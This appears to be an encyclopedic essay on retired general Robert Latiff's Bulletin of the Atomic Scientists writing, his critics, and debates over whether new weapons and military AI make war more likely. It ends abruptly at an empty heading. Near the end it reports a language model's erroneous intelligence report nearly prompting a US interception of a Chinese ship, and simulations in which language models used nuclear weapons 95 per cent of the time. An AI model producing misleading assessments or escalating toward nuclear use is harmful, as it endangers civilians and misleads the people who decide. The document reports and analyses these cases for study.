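# Robert Latiff's writing for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists

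## Robert Latiff and his work for the Bulletin

Robert Latiff is a retired US Air Force major general and trained materials scientist who writes and teaches about the ethics of new weapons. In October 2019 he joined the Science and Security Board of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine and website on man-made threats to humanity. The board, a panel of outside experts, advises the Bulletin's editors and sets the Doomsday Clock. The time left before midnight on the clock represents how close the board judges the world to be to catastrophe.

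Latiff's main concern is that military technology can make war more likely. Leaders who trust their weapons too much may be too ready to use them, and fast, complicated systems may draw countries into a war that nobody chose. A war can also escalate, growing in violence, in geographical extent or in the kinds of weapons used. The Bulletin has published little on these subjects in his own words. It ran an interview with him and an excerpt from one of his books, both in early 2022. Readers can find more in his books and in the board's collective statements.

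### From physics to spy satellites

Latiff earned a bachelor's degree in physics in 1971, a master's in materials science in 1973 and a doctorate in the same field in 1974, all from the University of Notre Dame in Indiana. He paid his way by joining the Reserve Officers' Training Corps (ROTC), which prepares students to become military officers. He recalls in the university's alumni profile, *Robert Latiff '71, '73 M.S., '74 Ph.D*, that he could not have gone there otherwise.

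Latiff entered active service in the Army in 1974. According to *Major General Robert H. Latiff*, an official U.S. Air Force biography from 2006, several of his early posts involved nuclear weapons. After a summer of infantry training, he spent half a year at the Army's Nuclear Weapons School in Alabama. He then led an infantry platoon in West Germany for a year, and from 1976 to 1978 he served there with ordnance units, where he commanded a depot of tactical nuclear weapons. These are meant for use on or near a battlefield and usually have a shorter range and lower yield than strategic weapons. NATO kept them in Europe to deter an attack by threatening unacceptable damage in response.

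After two years of teaching engineering at West Point, Latiff transferred to the Air Force in 1980. He was never a combat commander, and nearly all his Air Force posts involved developing, buying or running technology. This experience is relevant to his writing about armed forces' excessive enthusiasm for new technology. Between late 1983 and early 1987, he was a Pentagon staff officer responsible for particular programmes, including the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against Soviet missiles, and the National Aerospace Plane, a proposed hypersonic aircraft. In *Book excerpt*, Latiff (2022) cites both as examples of promises that went far beyond what the engineering could deliver.

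Latiff spent much of the 1990s working on warning systems. He managed the programme for a space defence operations centre and worked on the upgrade of Cheyenne Mountain, the bunker in Colorado from which the United States and Canada watched for an attack on North America. He then ran the Air Force programme for Joint STARS, a surveillance aircraft. In June 1999 he returned to Cheyenne Mountain and commanded its operations centre for fifteen months. The centre's staff had to detect a launch or an intrusion, then judge whether North America was really under attack and from what. When ballistic missiles are in flight, there are only minutes to do this. By January 2020, Latiff was studying how AI and autonomy affect military command and how they could lead to inadvertent war, as Amanda Skofstad reported in *Notre Dame expert to speak at 2020 Doomsday Clock announcement*. This research is relevant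 to the judgements made at Cheyenne Mountain, although he does not mention his work there in the excerpt.

His last posting was at the National Reconnaissance Office, the agency that builds and operates American spy satellites. He directed its advanced research from June 2002 and became deputy director for system engineering, in effect the chief architect, in November 2003. He had to make the satellites work with one another and, where possible, with civil and commercial systems. Spy satellites are obvious targets for anti-satellite weapons, which destroy, damage or disable satellites, so the Bulletin had good reason to question him about space.

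Latiff retired from the Air Force in 2006 and went into industry. According to the University of Notre Dame's *Robert Latiff*, he became chief technology officer of the space and geospatial intelligence business of Science Applications International Corporation, a large defence contractor, and later a private consultant and a board member of several high-technology companies. He has also chaired the National Materials and Manufacturing Board, one of the bodies through which the US National Academies advise the government. According to the University of Colorado Boulder's *Major General (Ret) Bob Latiff*, which lists him as a 2026 speaker, he was still consulting for companies, universities and the military. He is therefore part of the business whose influence he attacks in the excerpt. This gives his criticism some credibility, since it is unlikely to have pleased his clients. Readers of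 the Bulletin should also know about the connection, but the editor's note on the excerpt mentions only his seat on the board.

Latiff appears not to have worked on the research and development of nuclear weapons in the Air Force, although his alumni profile says he did. His official list of posts includes no such job. In the profile, Latiff himself says only that he "worked with nuclear weapons" and with the development of "all kinds of different things", and the profile's writer probably combined the two statements. The distinction matters a little because his direct experience was of guarding and maintaining nuclear weapons, and of being ready to release them on orders, which gives a different kind of knowledge from designing them.

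### The weapons course and the two books

Latiff dates his unease to the time he retired, three years after the United States invaded Iraq. Money was going into new weapons, and some of the research "began to worry me a little bit", he told the University of Notre Dame. He called the university's Reilly Center, which studies science, technology and values, and described his concerns. The centre asked him to help build a course and then to teach parts of it.

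The course covers the ethics of emerging weapons technologies, including drones, cyberwarfare, robotics, data mining and the enhancement of soldiers with prostheses or drugs. The robotics material includes autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. Many of the students are training to be officers. One of them, who appeared in a 2013 television feature about the class, went on to work on a nuclear submarine. The university regards the course as more or less the first of its kind. This is the university's assessment of its own teaching, but Latiff also says that many other places have since set up similar courses.

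The same concerns led Latiff to write two books. *Future War: Preparing for the New Global Battlefield* (2017) describes emerging military technology and the moral problems it raises. In the sequel, *Future Peace*, Latiff (2022) asks how to make war less likely when advanced weapons, hostility between the United States and its adversaries, an overstretched military and a poorly informed public all make it more likely.

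He did much of the work on the second book as a residential fellow at the University of Notre Dame in 2019–2020. The university lists the project as "Future Peace: Resisting War in a Networked World", but the book came out on 1 March 2022 with the subtitle *Technology, Aggression, and the Rush to War*.

### The Bulletin and its readers

According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), the Bulletin was founded in 1945 by Albert Einstein, J. Robert Oppenheimer and a group of University of Chicago scientists who had helped to make the first atomic weapons. Einstein had no part in building the bomb. The Bulletin introduced the Doomsday Clock in 1947. Its work still centres on nuclear weapons, but it now also covers climate change, biological threats and what it calls disruptive technologies, including AI.

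The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists describes its audience as science leaders, policy makers and the interested public. It has a journal, published by the academic publisher Routledge, and a website open to anybody. Neither is quite scholarly in the way a physics journal is, because contributors write to persuade as well as to inform. Latiff's excerpt, which the website files under "Analysis", is plainly an argument.

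*Welcoming new board members* (2019), the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' notice of Latiff's appointment, states that board members also serve as the magazine's editorial advisers. Latiff was therefore advising the Bulletin when it interviewed him and when it printed part of his book. Many magazines publish their advisers, and there is nothing improper in that, but the interview and the excerpt are poor evidence that editors with no tie to Latiff considered his views important.

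### What Latiff has published or said there

In order of date, the items by Latiff or with him are these:

- 23 January 2020, spoken comment. Latiff spoke in Washington at the event where the Bulletin moved the Clock to 100 seconds to midnight, as Robert Goulding, in *Reilly Center Professor Bob Latiff and the Doomsday Clock*, reported the same day.
- January 2022, interview. John Mecklin (2022), in *Robert Latiff on the worsening international security situation in space*, questioned him about the contest between countries for military and commercial advantage in space.
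- 29 March 2022, book excerpt. In "Urges to violence", a passage from *Future Peace*, Latiff writes about the fascination with powerful weapons and the influence of the arms industry as causes of war.

The list may be incomplete, because a magazine like the Bulletin also quotes its board members in news articles and short comments, which are easy to miss. The interview is easy to count twice, since the journal printed it under the name "Robert" and the website posted it on 17 January as Mecklin's *Rob Latiff on the worsening international security situation in space* (2022). Latiff is not known to have written an essay specially for the Bulletin, and neither of the two published pieces is mainly about Ukraine or AI.

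### How to read an excerpt, an interview and a board statement

The excerpt is the best evidence of what Latiff thinks, because he wrote it himself, at length and with some forty notes, rather than answering someone else's questions. The Bulletin ran it at the end of March 2022, when most readers would have had Russia's invasion of Ukraine in mind, so it could be mistaken for a response to the war. But the book came out only five days after the invasion began on 24 February, too soon for the text to have been written in response.

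Latiff wrote the text well before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. He introduces as "new data" military spending figures for 2019, which the Stockholm institute that compiles them released in April 2020. He cites a January 2017 US intelligence forecast as the latest in its series, which it was until the spring of 2021. He also mentions a "recent" drone attack on a Saudi oil refinery, almost certainly the one in September 2019. Most of the passage therefore probably dates from 2019 or 2020, which matches his fellowship year. He mentions Ukraine once, noting that non-state armed groups had used drones in the fighting there, but this must refer to the war that began in the country's east in 2014. The excerpt should not be read as his response to the invasion, although it is fair to ask whether the invasion supports his views.

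The excerpt is also only part of a larger argument. Latiff opens by listing what pushes countries towards force: technology and superweapons, the arms industry, the media, poor education, competition for resources, nationalism, and religious and ethnic hatred. A superweapon is a weapon that people expect to be powerful enough to decide or prevent wars by itself. The excerpt covers only the weapons and the arms industry. Latiff also asks how the urges to use force might be kept in check, but the excerpt ends before he answers. Readers who know him only from the Bulletin could easily take him for a pessimist with no remedies, although the stated purpose of the book is to find some.

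The Bulletin also does not seem to have rechecked the passage before printing it. Latiff writes that Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, made a statement just before his execution, but the Nuremberg court sentenced Speer to twenty years in prison, and he died of a stroke in 1981. A reader pointed out the error in a comment under the article, but gave a year of death that was off by one. The error does not affect the argument, but it is a reason to check the historical examples before relying on them.

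An interview gives weaker evidence for a different reason. Mecklin, the Bulletin's editor-in-chief, chose the subject, and the conversation fills three journal pages. It shows what Latiff said when asked about space, but not how much space matters to him compared with other dangers, and he may have passed over some topics because nobody asked about them. The interview also took place before Russia acknowledged, on 16 November 2021, that it had carried out an anti-satellite test the previous day, leaving debris that could threaten the International Space Station. Latiff therefore could not have been commenting on that admission, although the interview appeared in print some weeks after it.

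The web version of the interview includes a picture of a proposed American telescope on the moon, with a caption about how rivals can mistake innocent projects for threats. The caption may well paraphrase a point of Latiff's, but it has no quotation marks or attribution, so it is safest to treat it as the editors' own.

Latiff's brief public remarks are in his own words but contain little argument. Before the January 2020 event, he blamed the uncertainty of the period on "both technology and failures of leadership" in a statement released through Notre Dame, which Skofstad quotes. This suggests that he does not hold technology alone responsible, but the statement is too short to support much else.

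The whole Science and Security Board signs the yearly Clock statement, so nobody outside the board can tell which sentences Latiff drafted, which he argued for and which he merely accepted. A view can be attributed to him if it appears under his own name or in a direct quotation, but the Clock statement can only be attributed to the board as a whole.

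## Why new weapons can tempt countries into war

Latiff (2022), in *Urges to violence*, asks why countries resort to force so often and what new weapons have to do with it. He does not number his steps, but the argument runs roughly like this:

1. The old causes of war, such as nationalism and religious hatred, still operate.
2. New technology strengthens them. Leaders have less time to decide, weapons reach further, attackers can stay anonymous, and some weapons have become cheap.
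3. Awe at technology leads the public and its leaders to expect too much of new weapons, and of superweapons most of all.
4. The arms industry gains from warnings of danger, so it keeps supplying them.
5. Countries with large arsenals and too much faith in them therefore go to war more readily.

Few would dispute that the old causes of war persist. Latiff gives the effects of new technology only a few sentences, and he mostly leaves readers to work out how each change would make war more likely. A leader with minutes to decide has no time to negotiate. A country that can attack from far away risks fewer of its own people. Anonymity undermines deterrence, because a victim cannot threaten to hit back at an unknown attacker. Low prices bring in armed groups that could never have afforded an air force. All of this is plausible, but defenders can buy cheap drones too, which Latiff does not consider.

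Latiff spends much longer on awe. The historian Perry Miller used the phrase "technological sublime" for the almost religious reverence with which early Americans greeted new machines. David Nye, another historian, argued that this reverence and a belief in inevitable progress became part of American nationalism. Latiff extends the idea to weapons, drawing on the philosopher Edmund Burke, who held that anything terrible can be a source of the sublime, and on H. Bruce Franklin's history of American dreams about superweapons. In an 1898 novel that Franklin discusses, the hero wants the leading nations to hold so much destructive power that nobody dares to question it, and he expects peace to follow.

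Awe at new weapons can lead to war through boasting. Leaders boast about their weapons to deter adversaries, and Latiff fears that they come to believe their own boasts. He compares this to seduction, in which the promise of quick satisfaction makes people forget the consequences.

Latiff's history shows that many Americans have admired weapons, but not that any president chose war for that reason. Some of his examples are also weaker than they look. He quotes a "conservative educator" as a present-day voice calling for military superiority, but the writer was John Ashbrook, an Ohio congressman who died in 1982, and the quoted passage looks ahead to America's third century, which began in 1976. Albert Speer's statement is about how Hitler used technology to dominate his own country, not about going to war.

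### The nuclear depot and the hypersonic aircraft

Latiff is more persuasive about the appeal of weapons when he writes about himself. The depot he commanded in the 1970s held many hundreds of tactical nuclear weapons for NATO allies to use if the Soviet Union invaded western Europe. He was proud to be responsible for releasing them if the order came, but he writes that every incoming coded message gave him "a slight shiver of dread" and that he "rationalized".

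About thirty years later, as a senior officer, Latiff got a rare look at the detailed engineering of modern nuclear weapons and admired its cleverness. He also stood in a store deep underground among seemingly endless rows of thermonuclear warheads, each with the explosive power of roughly a million tons of TNT. After that, he found it "infinitely more difficult" to rationalise.

Both stories support the claim that weapons fascinate people who know them well, but not the claim that fascinated people are more ready to fight. Latiff's own dread of weapons grew as he learned more about them, and nobody ever fired the ones in his depot, which were there for deterrence.

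The hypersonic aircraft is a better example of technology clouding people's judgement. In 1986 Latiff and his fellow officers in the Pentagon's small Strategic Defense Initiative office worked for days on a few words for President Reagan's State of the Union speech. Reagan was to announce an aircraft that would carry passengers around the world at very high speed. In 1992 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, confirmed that such an aircraft might also attack satellites or deliver weapons.

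Ben Rich, who ran Lockheed's secretive Skunk Works aircraft division, doubted that anyone could build the plane in fifty years, let alone the three that Latiff says the government was advertising. He thought whoever came up with the speech should be fired. The three-year figure is puzzling, because Reagan told Congress that the plane might fly by the end of the following decade. Rich's doubts were justified either way, since the government cancelled the programme in the early 1990s, before anyone had built the aircraft.

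Latiff had helped to write the words that Rich ridiculed, so this is an insider's account of how officials oversell a weapon. But the overselling cost money and did not lead to war. Latiff also dismisses as "zealots" those who believe that Reagan's missile shield ended the Cold War by convincing the Soviet Union that it could not win, and he gives no reason for thinking them wrong. If they are even partly right, boasting about a weapon that nobody could build did some good.

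### Who gains from warnings of danger

Latiff describes arms fairs where salesmen hand out pens and flashlights beside rocket launchers. More seriously, he writes that companies send lobbyists to brief members of Congress, in classified sessions, on what foreign countries are developing. The lobbyists warn that the United States is falling behind Russia and China, and such a rivalry calls for large, expensive weapons. In 2018 the American defence industry employed more than 700 lobbyists and spent $126 million on lobbying. Weapons also provide so many jobs that politicians hesitate to oppose military adventures. Latiff says he is not accusing today's firms of the bribery and invented war scares that investigators found among arms makers of the First World War era.

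The arms industry can profit from a warning that is true, so its motive does not settle whether the danger is real. There is good evidence that companies influence what governments buy. In *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 12*, a set of scholarly book reviews, Lake, Coyne and colleagues (2016) recount how Northrop Grumman used lobbyists and political connections to keep one of its drones in production after members of the Air Force had suggested dropping it. Influencing purchases is different from influencing whether a country fights, and an arms maker can make a lot of money from a long rivalry without any fighting.

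Latiff uses 2019 figures from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) to show the scale of the business. Total military spending has since risen by about half. SIPRI (2026) gives the world total for 2025. Arab News' *Global military spending rises 2.9 percent despite US decline over Ukraine freeze* (2026) gives the American figure, and Voronoi's *World Defense Spending by Country* (2026) gives SIPRI's figures for China and Russia.

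| Military spending | 2019, as Latiff gives it | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| World | $1.9 trillion | $2.89 trillion |
| United States | $732 billion | $954 billion |
| China | $261 billion | $336 billion |
| Russia | $65.1 billion | $190 billion |

The comparison is rough because the dollar figures are not adjusted for inflation and the institute revises its whole series every year. Liang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trends in World Military Expenditure, 2025* that the new data replace all the data the institute published before. The American share of the total fell from 38 to 33 per cent, partly because the United States approved no new military aid for Ukraine in 2025.

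The hundred largest arms makers had record revenue of $766 billion in 2025, up 7.7 per cent on the year before, according to *Global arms-industry revenue climbs to record in 2025, SIPRI reports* (Ruitenberg, 2026). Latiff's point about arms makers profiting from great-power rivalry therefore looks stronger than when he made it, but his suggestion that they talk governments into spending does not, because the war in Ukraine explains much of the growth. Russia spent about as much on its military in 2021 as in 2019, and nearly tripled its budget only after it invaded Ukraine.

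### The fourfold figure

According to Latiff, the political scientist Jonathan Caverley found that a one-standard-deviation increase in average defence spending increases the risk of military aggression fourfold.

A standard deviation measures how far countries typically lie from the average. If spending followed a bell curve, a country one standard deviation above the average would outspend about five countries in six. The number therefore compares an ordinary country with a heavy spender, and doesn't measure the effect of a government adding a few per cent to its budget.

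How alarming a fourfold risk is depends on the starting risk. Suppose, for illustration, that an average country has a 1 in 100 chance of starting a military confrontation in any year. The heavy spender's chance would still be only 4 in 100. Over twenty years, however, the heavy spender would have about a 56 per cent chance of starting at least one, compared with about 18 per cent for the average country.

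*Analyses of arming and war*, the statistical chapter of Caverley's book (2014), compares a country's stock of military equipment with the number of people in its forces, which is a narrower measure than spending. Two countries could each spend $50 billion, one on a million soldiers with rifles and the other on a hundred thousand with aircraft and satellites, but only the second would have what Caverley calls a heavily capitalised military. "Average defense spending" may be Latiff's shorthand for spending per soldier, which would fit the rest of the book, but most readers will take it to mean the size of the budget.

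The finding also covers fewer countries than Latiff implies. In his reply to the reviewers in Lake and colleagues, Caverley says that democracies with heavily capitalised militaries are more likely to use force to change the international status quo, but that non-democracies with such militaries are not. Caverley's *Democratic Militarism* is mainly about "small wars", which strong states choose to fight against much weaker opponents. The fourfold figure therefore does not help predict how Russia or China will behave, or the risk of a war between great powers.

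Latiff cites Caverley in a passage about the arms industry, but Caverley blames voters rather than the industry. He argues that when a military relies on machines, few families lose anyone, and in the United States richer taxpayers cover most of the bill. The average voter gets the benefits of force at someone else's expense, and so asks for more of it. Caverley told Holland (2014), in *Does Rising Inequality Make a Democracy More Warlike?*, that war becomes "an exercise in check-writing". In the American and Israeli polls he studied, poorer people were more willing to use the military.

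Caverley also tested the rival theory that elites exaggerate threats for selfish reasons, such as selling weapons. If it were true, he reasoned, people's sense of threat would vary with their income. It did not after he controlled for education. The test is not decisive, because a good scare campaign might frighten rich and poor alike. But his work gives the arms-industry theory no support, and it fits a different complaint in *Future Peace* much better, that a volunteer army lets most Americans ignore the wars their country fights. In *Conclusion*, the chapter from which Latiff takes the fourfold figure, Caverley (2014) says that low casualties among the intervening forces help make such wars possible and help explain why they last so long.

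### Does spending cause aggression, or does danger cause both?

A hostile neighbour may lead a country both to buy more aircraft and to get into more fights, in which case the aircraft might not cause the fights. Caverley himself found that democracies facing a strategic threat put more of their defence budget into equipment. David Lake calls Caverley's evidence impressive but advises caution about the causal argument, because the underlying theory about voters and taxes has done poorly in tests on subjects other than defence (Lake and colleagues).

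In *Military Spending and War*, Benmelech and Monteiro (2025) studied spending directly, using data on 161 countries over 75 years. They found that a country was no more likely to be in an armed conflict in the year it raised its military budget, or in the next two or three years, after allowing for lasting differences between countries, worldwide trends and recent fighting. Ten years after a rise of 12 per cent, the average size of a yearly change, the risk of conflict was 2 per cent lower than its usual level of 26 per cent, a fall of only about half a percentage point.

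This is awkward for Latiff because the method is biased in favour of his argument. Governments often arm when they expect a war, which should make spending look more dangerous than it is, yet the economists found no increase in risk. However, most of the conflicts in their data were civil wars, and the country-by-country figures showed no clear effect on wars between states. The same 12 per cent rise went with a 3.6 per cent fall in long-run risk for democracies and a 0.84 per cent increase for autocracies. The small part of the evidence that supports Latiff therefore concerns autocracies, and he writes mostly about the United States.

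Caverley could still be right, since a democracy can change how it equips its forces without changing its budget. But his number does not prove that bigger defence budgets cause wars.

### Deterrence and Latiff's use of Marshall

In *From Future War to Future Peace*, George Lucas (2022) of the US Naval Academy puts the case for deterrence directly to Latiff. The paper appeared in a special issue of the philosophy journal *Existenz* about Latiff's book. The issue is dated spring 2022, but Lucas and Latiff both discuss the war in Gaza that began in October 2023. Lucas argues that hydrogen bombs and long-range missiles mostly prevented war because they were too destructive to use. Tactical nuclear weapons, the kind Latiff had guarded, did not cause any war either. Lucas admits that this peace was incomplete, since the rival powers fought through proxies, and that it required both sides to have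 the weapons.

In *Technology as a Challenge to Peace*, published in the same issue, Latiff (2022) answers that nuclear weapons are a special case. That reply weakens his own argument considerably. The depot and the buried warheads are his most vivid examples, and if nuclear weapons are special, they reveal little about drones or missiles. The same is true of the bombing of Japan. Latiff quotes J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the bomb, as saying that the decision to use it "was implicit in the project". The bombing is a strong example of a weapon creating pressure for its own use, but the United States was already at war.

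The excerpt ends with a more careful answer to believers in deterrence. Latiff cites the speech George Marshall gave for his 1953 Nobel Peace Prize. Marshall had been the US Army's chief of staff in the Second World War and later secretary of state. Latiff cites him for the view that a large military, however necessary, is too narrow a foundation for a lasting peace. He adds that Marshall thought great imbalances of military power were dangerous, which implied a need for arms control. Marshall's standing as a soldier adds weight to the case against relying on weapons alone. But he accepted that military strength was necessary, so his view doesn't count against deterrence, and someone could fully agree with him and still want a larger defence budget.

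### What Latiff conceded to his critics

In Latiff's summary, *Future Peace* describes a high-technology military that politicians overuse and the public ignores. His first book was largely about the ethics of fighting wars, while this one is about decisions to start them. His remedies include better education, and conscription for everyone so that nobody could ignore a war. He thinks both might take generations, and he does not expect the United States to bring back the draft unless someone attacks it at home.

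Lucas objects to the central claim. He says wars have political and economic causes, and technology changes how destructive they are but not how often they happen. He cannot think of a war fought because drones or guided bombs existed. The new devices in Ukraine have mostly helped the defenders. Since the 1970s, engineers have also made many weapons smaller and more precise, and Lucas credits this change with reducing civilian deaths.

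Latiff concedes the main point, agreeing that wars are political and saying that if he suggested that technology causes more of them, he "sent the wrong message". He did suggest something close to that in the excerpt, where he wrote that modern weapons "invite a resort to armed conflict". He now claims that unquestioning belief in new weapons contributes to leaders' decisions to fight, but admits that this is hard to prove. He says only that the accuracy of precision weapons may encourage more use, and leaves the question open.

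Latiff's example of such belief is Vladimir Putin, who he says announced a series of new missiles in the months before invading Ukraine. Putin had presented those missiles in March 2018, almost four years before the invasion. Latiff says only that they may have influenced the decision if Putin believed his own claims. The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 is a better example. Caverley, in Lake and colleagues, describes how Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, was eager to show what high-technology warfare could do and cut the invasion force to 160,000. Faith in technology clearly shaped the plan, but it is harder to establish whether it also shaped the decision to invade.

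Lucas is closer to Latiff than he seems. He agrees that low casualties and a volunteer army shield the public from the results of its leaders' policies, which makes force look simpler than diplomacy. If so, technology does make war easier to choose, through its effect on voters. Caverley proposes the same mechanism, and it is probably the most defensible version of Latiff's argument.

Bratton (2024), in *Accidental Escalation and Future of War and Peace*, raises different objections. Patrick Bratton teaches at the US Army War College, and in twenty years of military education he has rarely heard officers predict an easy war. That counts against the idea that technology has made the military overconfident, although it is little evidence about the politicians who decide whether to go to war. He also complains that Latiff lists many causes of war without ranking them and concentrates on the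 United States. He asks whether it would be enough for Americans to follow all of Latiff's advice if other powers did not. Latiff concedes that this would not bring peace by itself, but argues that when America invests in new weapons, other countries often follow. He responds to the complaint about ranking by saying that he would not have mentioned a cause unless he thought it important, which does not explain which causes matter most.

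Bratton accepts Latiff's warning about accidents. He thinks the main danger in *Future Peace* is a war that nobody wants, started because automated systems and the pressure to act quickly have taken the choice away from leaders. He regrets only that Latiff did not use the work of Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied Cold War accidents that might have led to nuclear war. Sagan argued that accidents are inevitable in organisations whose parts interact in ways their designers did not foresee, and that they are hard to contain when everything happens too fast to interrupt. Latiff agrees that he should have cited this work. It would also have given him a better reply to Lucas than calling nuclear weapons a special case, because if accidents came close to starting a nuclear war, the long peace resulted from luck as well as deterrence.

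## How AI, space weapons and the war in Ukraine could widen a conflict

In *Urges to violence*, Latiff tells the story of the sorcerer's apprentice to make a point similar to Sagan's about accidents, though he did not use Sagan's work. The apprentice, tired of fetching water, enchants a broom to do it for him and then can't stop it. When he splits the broom, the water comes twice as fast, and the flood ends only when the sorcerer returns. "Command is one thing, mastery quite another," Latiff concludes. The apprentice has command because the broom starts when he tells it to, but mastery would also require knowing what it will do next and how to make it stop.

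Latiff then applies this to AI. He reports that writers on its dangers consider it by nature "not understandable or predictable", so even the sorcerers may be unable to control it. He names none of these writers and gives no example of an AI weapon. Elsewhere in the excerpt he warns that new technology leaves much less time to act. These are three separate worries: operators don't understand the system, nobody can predict what it will do, and it acts too fast for anyone to step in. An army would need a different remedy for each, so it helps to consider all three worries for a single weapon.

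### A drone that loses its radio link

In 2013, long before the excerpt appeared, Latiff co-wrote a Wall Street Journal article about drones, "With Drone Warfare, America Approaches the Robo-Rubicon". Since then, both sides in the war in Ukraine have jammed the radio links between drones and their pilots, which gives armies a strong reason to make drones more independent. Engineers have given some drones software that can finish an attack without a pilot.

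Suppose a pilot sends such a drone towards a road that enemy trucks use, and the link fails two kilometres from the road. The software compares the camera's pictures with patterns it learned from thousands of images of vehicles and picks the best match, and the drone dives at it.

The pilot doesn't know which patterns the software relies on. That alone isn't alarming, since few soldiers could explain how a guided shell works. But they do need to know when the weapon fails, such as when snow covers an ambulance's markings and the software mistakes it for a supply truck. Soldiers can learn this in training only if the maker knows it, and makers of this kind of software often don't. Latiff's worry about the sorcerers, who make the weapons, is therefore more serious than his worry about the apprentices, who use them.

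Commanders can estimate how often the drone will err, so the claim that nobody can predict it is too strong. If tests show that it picks the right kind of vehicle 95 times in 100, a commander can't say what one drone will do but can expect about 50 wrong hits from a thousand. Artillery officers make similar estimates about stray shells. But the 95 per cent comes from a test range, and smoke, wrecks and enemy decoys will all change it by an unknown amount. An AI weapon is predictable only to the extent that the war resembles the tests, and the enemy has every reason to make it differ. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Chatham House, 2025) raises the same problem for nuclear decisions, where peacetime data may be a poor guide to a crisis.

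The drone's speed hardly matters once the link is lost, because the pilot couldn't stop it even if it took an hour to arrive. Somebody gave up control earlier, by deciding that a drone without a link should carry on rather than turn back. An army can also limit where and for how long the drone may attack. Speed is a much bigger problem in missile defence, where a ship's crew may have only seconds to respond.

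Mistakenly hitting one truck would not widen a war, but the same mistake could if the drone had drifted across a border and hit a convoy from a country that was not fighting.

### Reichberg's reply

Gregory Reichberg of the Peace Research Institute Oslo reviewed *Future Peace* in the same issue of *Existenz* as Lucas and Bratton. In *Risks of Weaponry Integrated with Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he complains that Latiff condemns all military AI for the faults of one kind. The US Navy's Aegis system, which defends ships against missiles, relies mainly on knowledge supplied by human experts. Engineers understand this older method well and have tested Aegis for years, and Reichberg thinks its benefits outweigh the known risks. Latiff's fears apply much better to neural networks, which learn from data and reach results in ways that even their designers can't trace.

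Latiff accepts this in his *Existenz* essay. He now distinguishes systems built on expert knowledge and orderly data from those that learn from huge, uneven collections of data, such as large language models. He is also less worried about AI in predictable fields like logistics. This corrects the excerpt, because it means that only some kinds of AI are unpredictable by nature. Regulators have been slow to make a similar distinction. Rajan and other AI researchers (2025) argue that existing frameworks do not separate AI-powered weapons from conventional autonomous ones.

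Reichberg finds two arguments in *Future Peace* that AI would make war more likely. The first is that leaders may fight more readily if machines replace soldiers, because fewer lives would be at risk. This resembles Caverley's argument about voters. The second is that an error could start a war by accident if nobody fully understands the machines. Reichberg considers both arguments plausible but wants evidence for them.

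He also quotes a counterargument from Nathan Leys, a security analyst. When an autonomous weapon strays into another country, that country's government can treat the intrusion as a malfunction and let it pass. Shooting down an unmanned aircraft also leaves no grieving families to demand revenge. The argument has some merit. About twenty Russian drones entered Poland in September 2025, Polish and allied forces shot some of them down, and no war followed. But the excuse of a malfunction works only while the country that was entered is willing to believe it, and a government could deliberately use it to test its neighbour's defences.

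Reichberg adds a danger that he says Latiff doesn't expressly mention. A country that fears its rival is about to gain a decisive lead in AI may attack first, or may rush weapons into service without proper testing. Testing an advanced system can take eight years or more, the head of a Norwegian defence company told him, and few governments in an arms race will want to wait that long.

### When AI informs the people who decide

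*Future Peace* focuses less on drones than on AI in command systems and in "decision support", software that gathers and interprets information for commanders. Latiff expected intelligence analysis to be the first use, because analysts already had more drone footage than they could watch. Reichberg thinks Latiff is right to stress these systems. A human still gives the order, but under severe time pressure may rely on whatever the machine produces.

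*AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) recounts a CNN report of a recent case that fits this closely. In the spring of 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a large language model to write an intelligence report. The intelligence report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces quickly prepared to intercept the ship. People were in charge throughout, and no weapon acted by itself.

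The most alarming possibility is that AI could contribute to a nuclear war. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that no government will let a machine decide on a launch, because political leaders do not give away the most important decision of their lives and there is no data from past nuclear wars to train a machine on. In late 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to keep AI out of launch decisions, which was easy because neither would have considered allowing it. Simulations can therefore mislead. In one from King's College London, language models used nuclear weapons 95 per cent of the time, but no government plans to give them that choice.

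AI Frontiers argues that the danger of AI lies in its effect on human decisions. Countries may race to build it and end up feeling less secure, or misjudge what their own systems and their enemies' can do. AI also helps to guide hypersonic glide weapons around sensors and defences. Leaders have usually had about 15 to 30 minutes to verify an attack and choose a response, and these weapons could leave them less than ten. Latiff's warning about shortened time frames is strongest here, because a leader would have to make a very grave decision with little time to check the facts.

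In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, a Bulletin article, Slovic and Lin (2026) agree that people would make the fatal decision. They worry more about human psychology, especially "psychic numbing", the failure of feelings to keep pace with the number of victims. They describe an experiment in which nearly 3,000 American adults read about a winnable ground war with Iran. In the scenario, a nuclear strike on a city would end the war sooner and save American troops.

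| What participants could choose | Support for a nuclear strike |
|---|---|
| Ground war, or a strike killing 100,000 civilians | 31.6% |
| Ground war, or a strike killing 2 million civilians | 27.6% |
| Ground war, or either strike | about 40% in total, with 5.1% for the larger |

Participants' support for a nuclear strike fell by only four percentage points when the expected deaths were twenty times higher. When participants saw both strikes together, most rejected the larger one, but it made the smaller one look moderate, and total support for using nuclear weapons rose. Since the participants had explicit casualty estimates, Slovic and Lin argue that more accurate AI would not be enough to prevent a terrible decision. They want institutions that protect leaders from their own worst impulses.

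The experiment is good evidence about numbing, but it didn't involve AI, so it is only weak evidence about AI's effects. Its participants were ordinary citizens with no advisers and no responsibility for the result. Still, Slovic and Lin have found a gap in the reassuring half of the AI Frontiers argument. A president who would never ask a machine whether to launch might still decide confidently using an assessment of the situation that machines had helped produce. In the case of the Chinese ship, the AI's influence came through an analyst's report, well before any question of a launch arose.

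The 2026 war between the United States and Iran offers some counterevidence. According to AI Frontiers, American forces hit more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks, and all parties used AI to track and choose targets. That is roughly one American strike every four minutes. Many teams work at once, so approving a strike could take longer than that, but the pace must have limited how carefully people could check. Even so, AI Frontiers finds no link between AI and the decision to go to war, and the conflict did not become nuclear despite the heavy use of AI.

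### Rules for autonomous weapons

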